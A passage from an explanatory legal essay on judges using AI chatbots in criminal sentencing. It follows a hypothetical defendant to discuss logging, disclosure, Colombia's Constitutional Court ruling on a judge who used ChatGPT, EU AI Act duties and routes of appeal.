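A log could show what the judge asked, what the AI produced and what she changed. In Adam's case it would show a request for a sentence, a proposal of eighteen months and a final sentence of fifteen. It wouldn't prove anchoring, because nothing records the twelve months she had in mind. If the software had required her to enter a provisional sentence first, the log would show that she moved from twelve to fifteen, and she would have to consider why.

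Logs have other limits. If a log shows that a judge left a draft unchanged, the draft may have been good or the judge may not have read it. A log also covers only the tool it is built into, so if Adam's judge used her own chatbot, the court's system would have no record of it. Kerala requires courts to record how they verified each output, which is more informative than a list of edits but depends on courts filling in the record honestly.

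CEPEJ recommends full traceability, including detailed records of inputs, outputs and errors. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires organisations using them to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months is short for a criminal case. If Adam's lawyer first suspected AI use a year after the sentence, the court might lawfully have deleted the logs, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

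Deciding who may read the log is harder, because judges may fear that superiors will use it to monitor their thinking, and many legal systems keep deliberations secret. The highest court in Chubut relied on that secrecy when it restored Payalef's conviction. A court could reduce the danger by sealing the logs and letting only appeal judges open them, and only when a party gives a specific reason. Court administrators could still receive totals, such as how often judges change a proposed sentence.

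### Disclosure and the Colombian ruling

Under CEPEJ's guidelines, parties have a right to know which elements of a decision generative AI helped with. Adam's lawyer would learn nothing from a notice on every judgment that "the court may use AI", but would know to check the length of the sentence if told that AI had proposed it.

Colombia's Constitutional Court has ruled on a judge who disclosed his use of AI in detail. Juan Manuel Padilla was hearing a mother's request that her autistic son be excused from paying for medical appointments, therapy and transport, which the family couldn't afford, La Página reported. He was the second judge to hear the case. He asked ChatGPT legal questions about autistic children's right to health and copied the questions and answers into the reasons for his judgment of 30 January 2023, according to Mi Manizales del Alma (2024). Padilla said such tools should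 help judges draft texts, not replace the judges.

Three judges of the Constitutional Court reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), dated 2 August 2024. They found that Padilla's use of ChatGPT had not violated due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before turning to the chatbot. The court allowed judges to use AI to support their own reasoning but not to replace it, and told them to disclose their use of it and verify the output. It also ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the council that administers the judiciary, to send the ruling to every judicial office in the country, which the council did in *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

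The ruling gives the decide-first model some legal weight, because the court relied partly on the order of events in deciding whether Padilla had done his job. But a judge can easily misstate that order, and only a timestamped log would show that the judge had read ChatGPT's answer first.

Padilla also made the review much easier by publishing the questions and answers. If a judge hides the conversation, the parties have nothing to challenge. A disclosure rule mainly exposes the judges who follow it unless courts penalise concealment more than disclosed misuse. The penalty would also have to be likely, but the Chubut case showed that courts may discover hidden AI use only by luck.

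### Seeing the inputs and method

A defendant who learns that software influenced the sentence needs to know what information the software received. Adam's lawyer could compare that information with the file and find, for example, that the judge had uploaded the police report but not the later statement about the returned goods. As in *Loomis*, though, checking the inputs won't show whether the software gave a correct fact too much weight.

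For a simple score like Virginia's, publishing the formula largely solves that problem. For LLMs, CEPEJ goes much further and recommends that courts use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. Taken literally, this recommendation would probably exclude every leading LLM. An LLM can write an explanation of its proposal, but that explanation may not match the computation that produced the proposal.

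A more practical rule would give the defence the judge's instructions, the AI's output and a chance to run the same model again. Adam's lawyer could run the instructions with and without the mention of the returned goods and compare the proposed sentences. Because an LLM's answers vary, she would need to run each set of instructions perhaps fifty times. If the average stayed at eighteen months either way, she could argue that a mitigating factor had no effect on the model's proposal. This works only if the court has kept access to the version of the model that the judge used. Wisconsin's written warnings about COMPAS don't give a defendant a way to run this kind of test.

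Under *Article 86* of the AI Act, on the Commission's website, a person, such as a defendant, who is significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can obtain a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article itself has not been postponed, but the high-risk classification it relies on has, so it will probably have little effect on courts before December 2027. Even then, a judge could reply that she based the sentence on the file and only consulted the software, much as the judge in *Loomis* said that the score had made no difference.

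### Discovering and appealing the AI's role

In most legal systems, Adam could appeal on the ground that the judge overlooked the return of the goods, even without knowing about the chatbot. He would find it much harder to challenge the three months that the proposal added.

| Rules | Could Adam learn about the chatbot? | Could he appeal because of it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, before December 2027 | Probably not through the Act | The Act provides no appeal |
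| EU AI Act, afterwards | Yes, if the rules for high-risk systems apply | The Act provides an explanation, not a new sentence |
| CEPEJ guidelines | Yes, including which parts it helped with | They recommend a special procedure, but don't create one |
| UNESCO guidelines | They favour auditability | They don't create an appeal |
| Colombia | The judge should disclose it | Yes, if the AI replaced her reasoning |
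| Brazil | Only if the judge mentions it or an audit finds it | Unclear, though the use breaks the rules |
| Chubut, Argentina | Not from her deliberations, which are secret | Only if it affected a constitutional guarantee or harmed him |
| England and Wales | Generally not | Mainly for errors in the sentence or reasons |
| California | Judges need only consider disclosing it | Mainly for errors in the sentence or reasons |

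Once the postponed European duties apply, Article 26 will require courts that use a high-risk system to help make decisions to tell the people affected. Adam's case may still not be covered, because the classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and the chatbot's maker probably didn't intend it for sentencing. The Act can treat someone who uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose as its provider, with a provider's duties, but somebody would first have to discover that the judge had used the chatbot this way.

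Brazil's public register would not list a judge's private chatbot. Asking an external LLM to propose how the law applies to the defendant's case would probably be a forbidden high-risk use. Proof of a breach would more clearly support a disciplinary complaint than a reduction in the defendant's sentence.

Under Colombia's ruling, Adam has a stronger argument than the child's mother had in Padilla's case, because his judge asked the chatbot for a sentence before deciding on one. He could argue that the chatbot partly replaced her judgment. She could answer that she rejected eighteen months and chose fifteen herself, and without a record of her provisional twelve, an appeal court might well believe her. The missing record would also make it hard for him to meet Chubut's test.

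The Indian Supreme Court's rule on hallucinated precedents wouldn't help Adam either, because the judgment in his case cites only real ones. A rule annulling every judgment written with undisclosed AI assistance would cover his case, but it would also annul correct judgments in which the AI had only corrected punctuation.

A narrower ground of appeal would address anchoring better. If the defence showed that a judge had secretly obtained a proposed sentence before settling on her own, a different judge could resentence Adam from the file, without seeing the proposal or the first judge's sentence. Adam wouldn't have to prove how many months the proposal added, which is nearly impossible in a single case. The victim and the prosecution wouldn't have to repeat the whole case, since nobody disputes his guilty plea.

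CEPEJ asks for specific procedures to challenge decisions influenced by AI but doesn't say what form they should take. It also recommends that judges remain solely responsible for their decisions and that the state compensate people for harm caused by AI failures in court. If the appeal succeeded after Adam had served all fifteen months, compensation might be the only remedy left.
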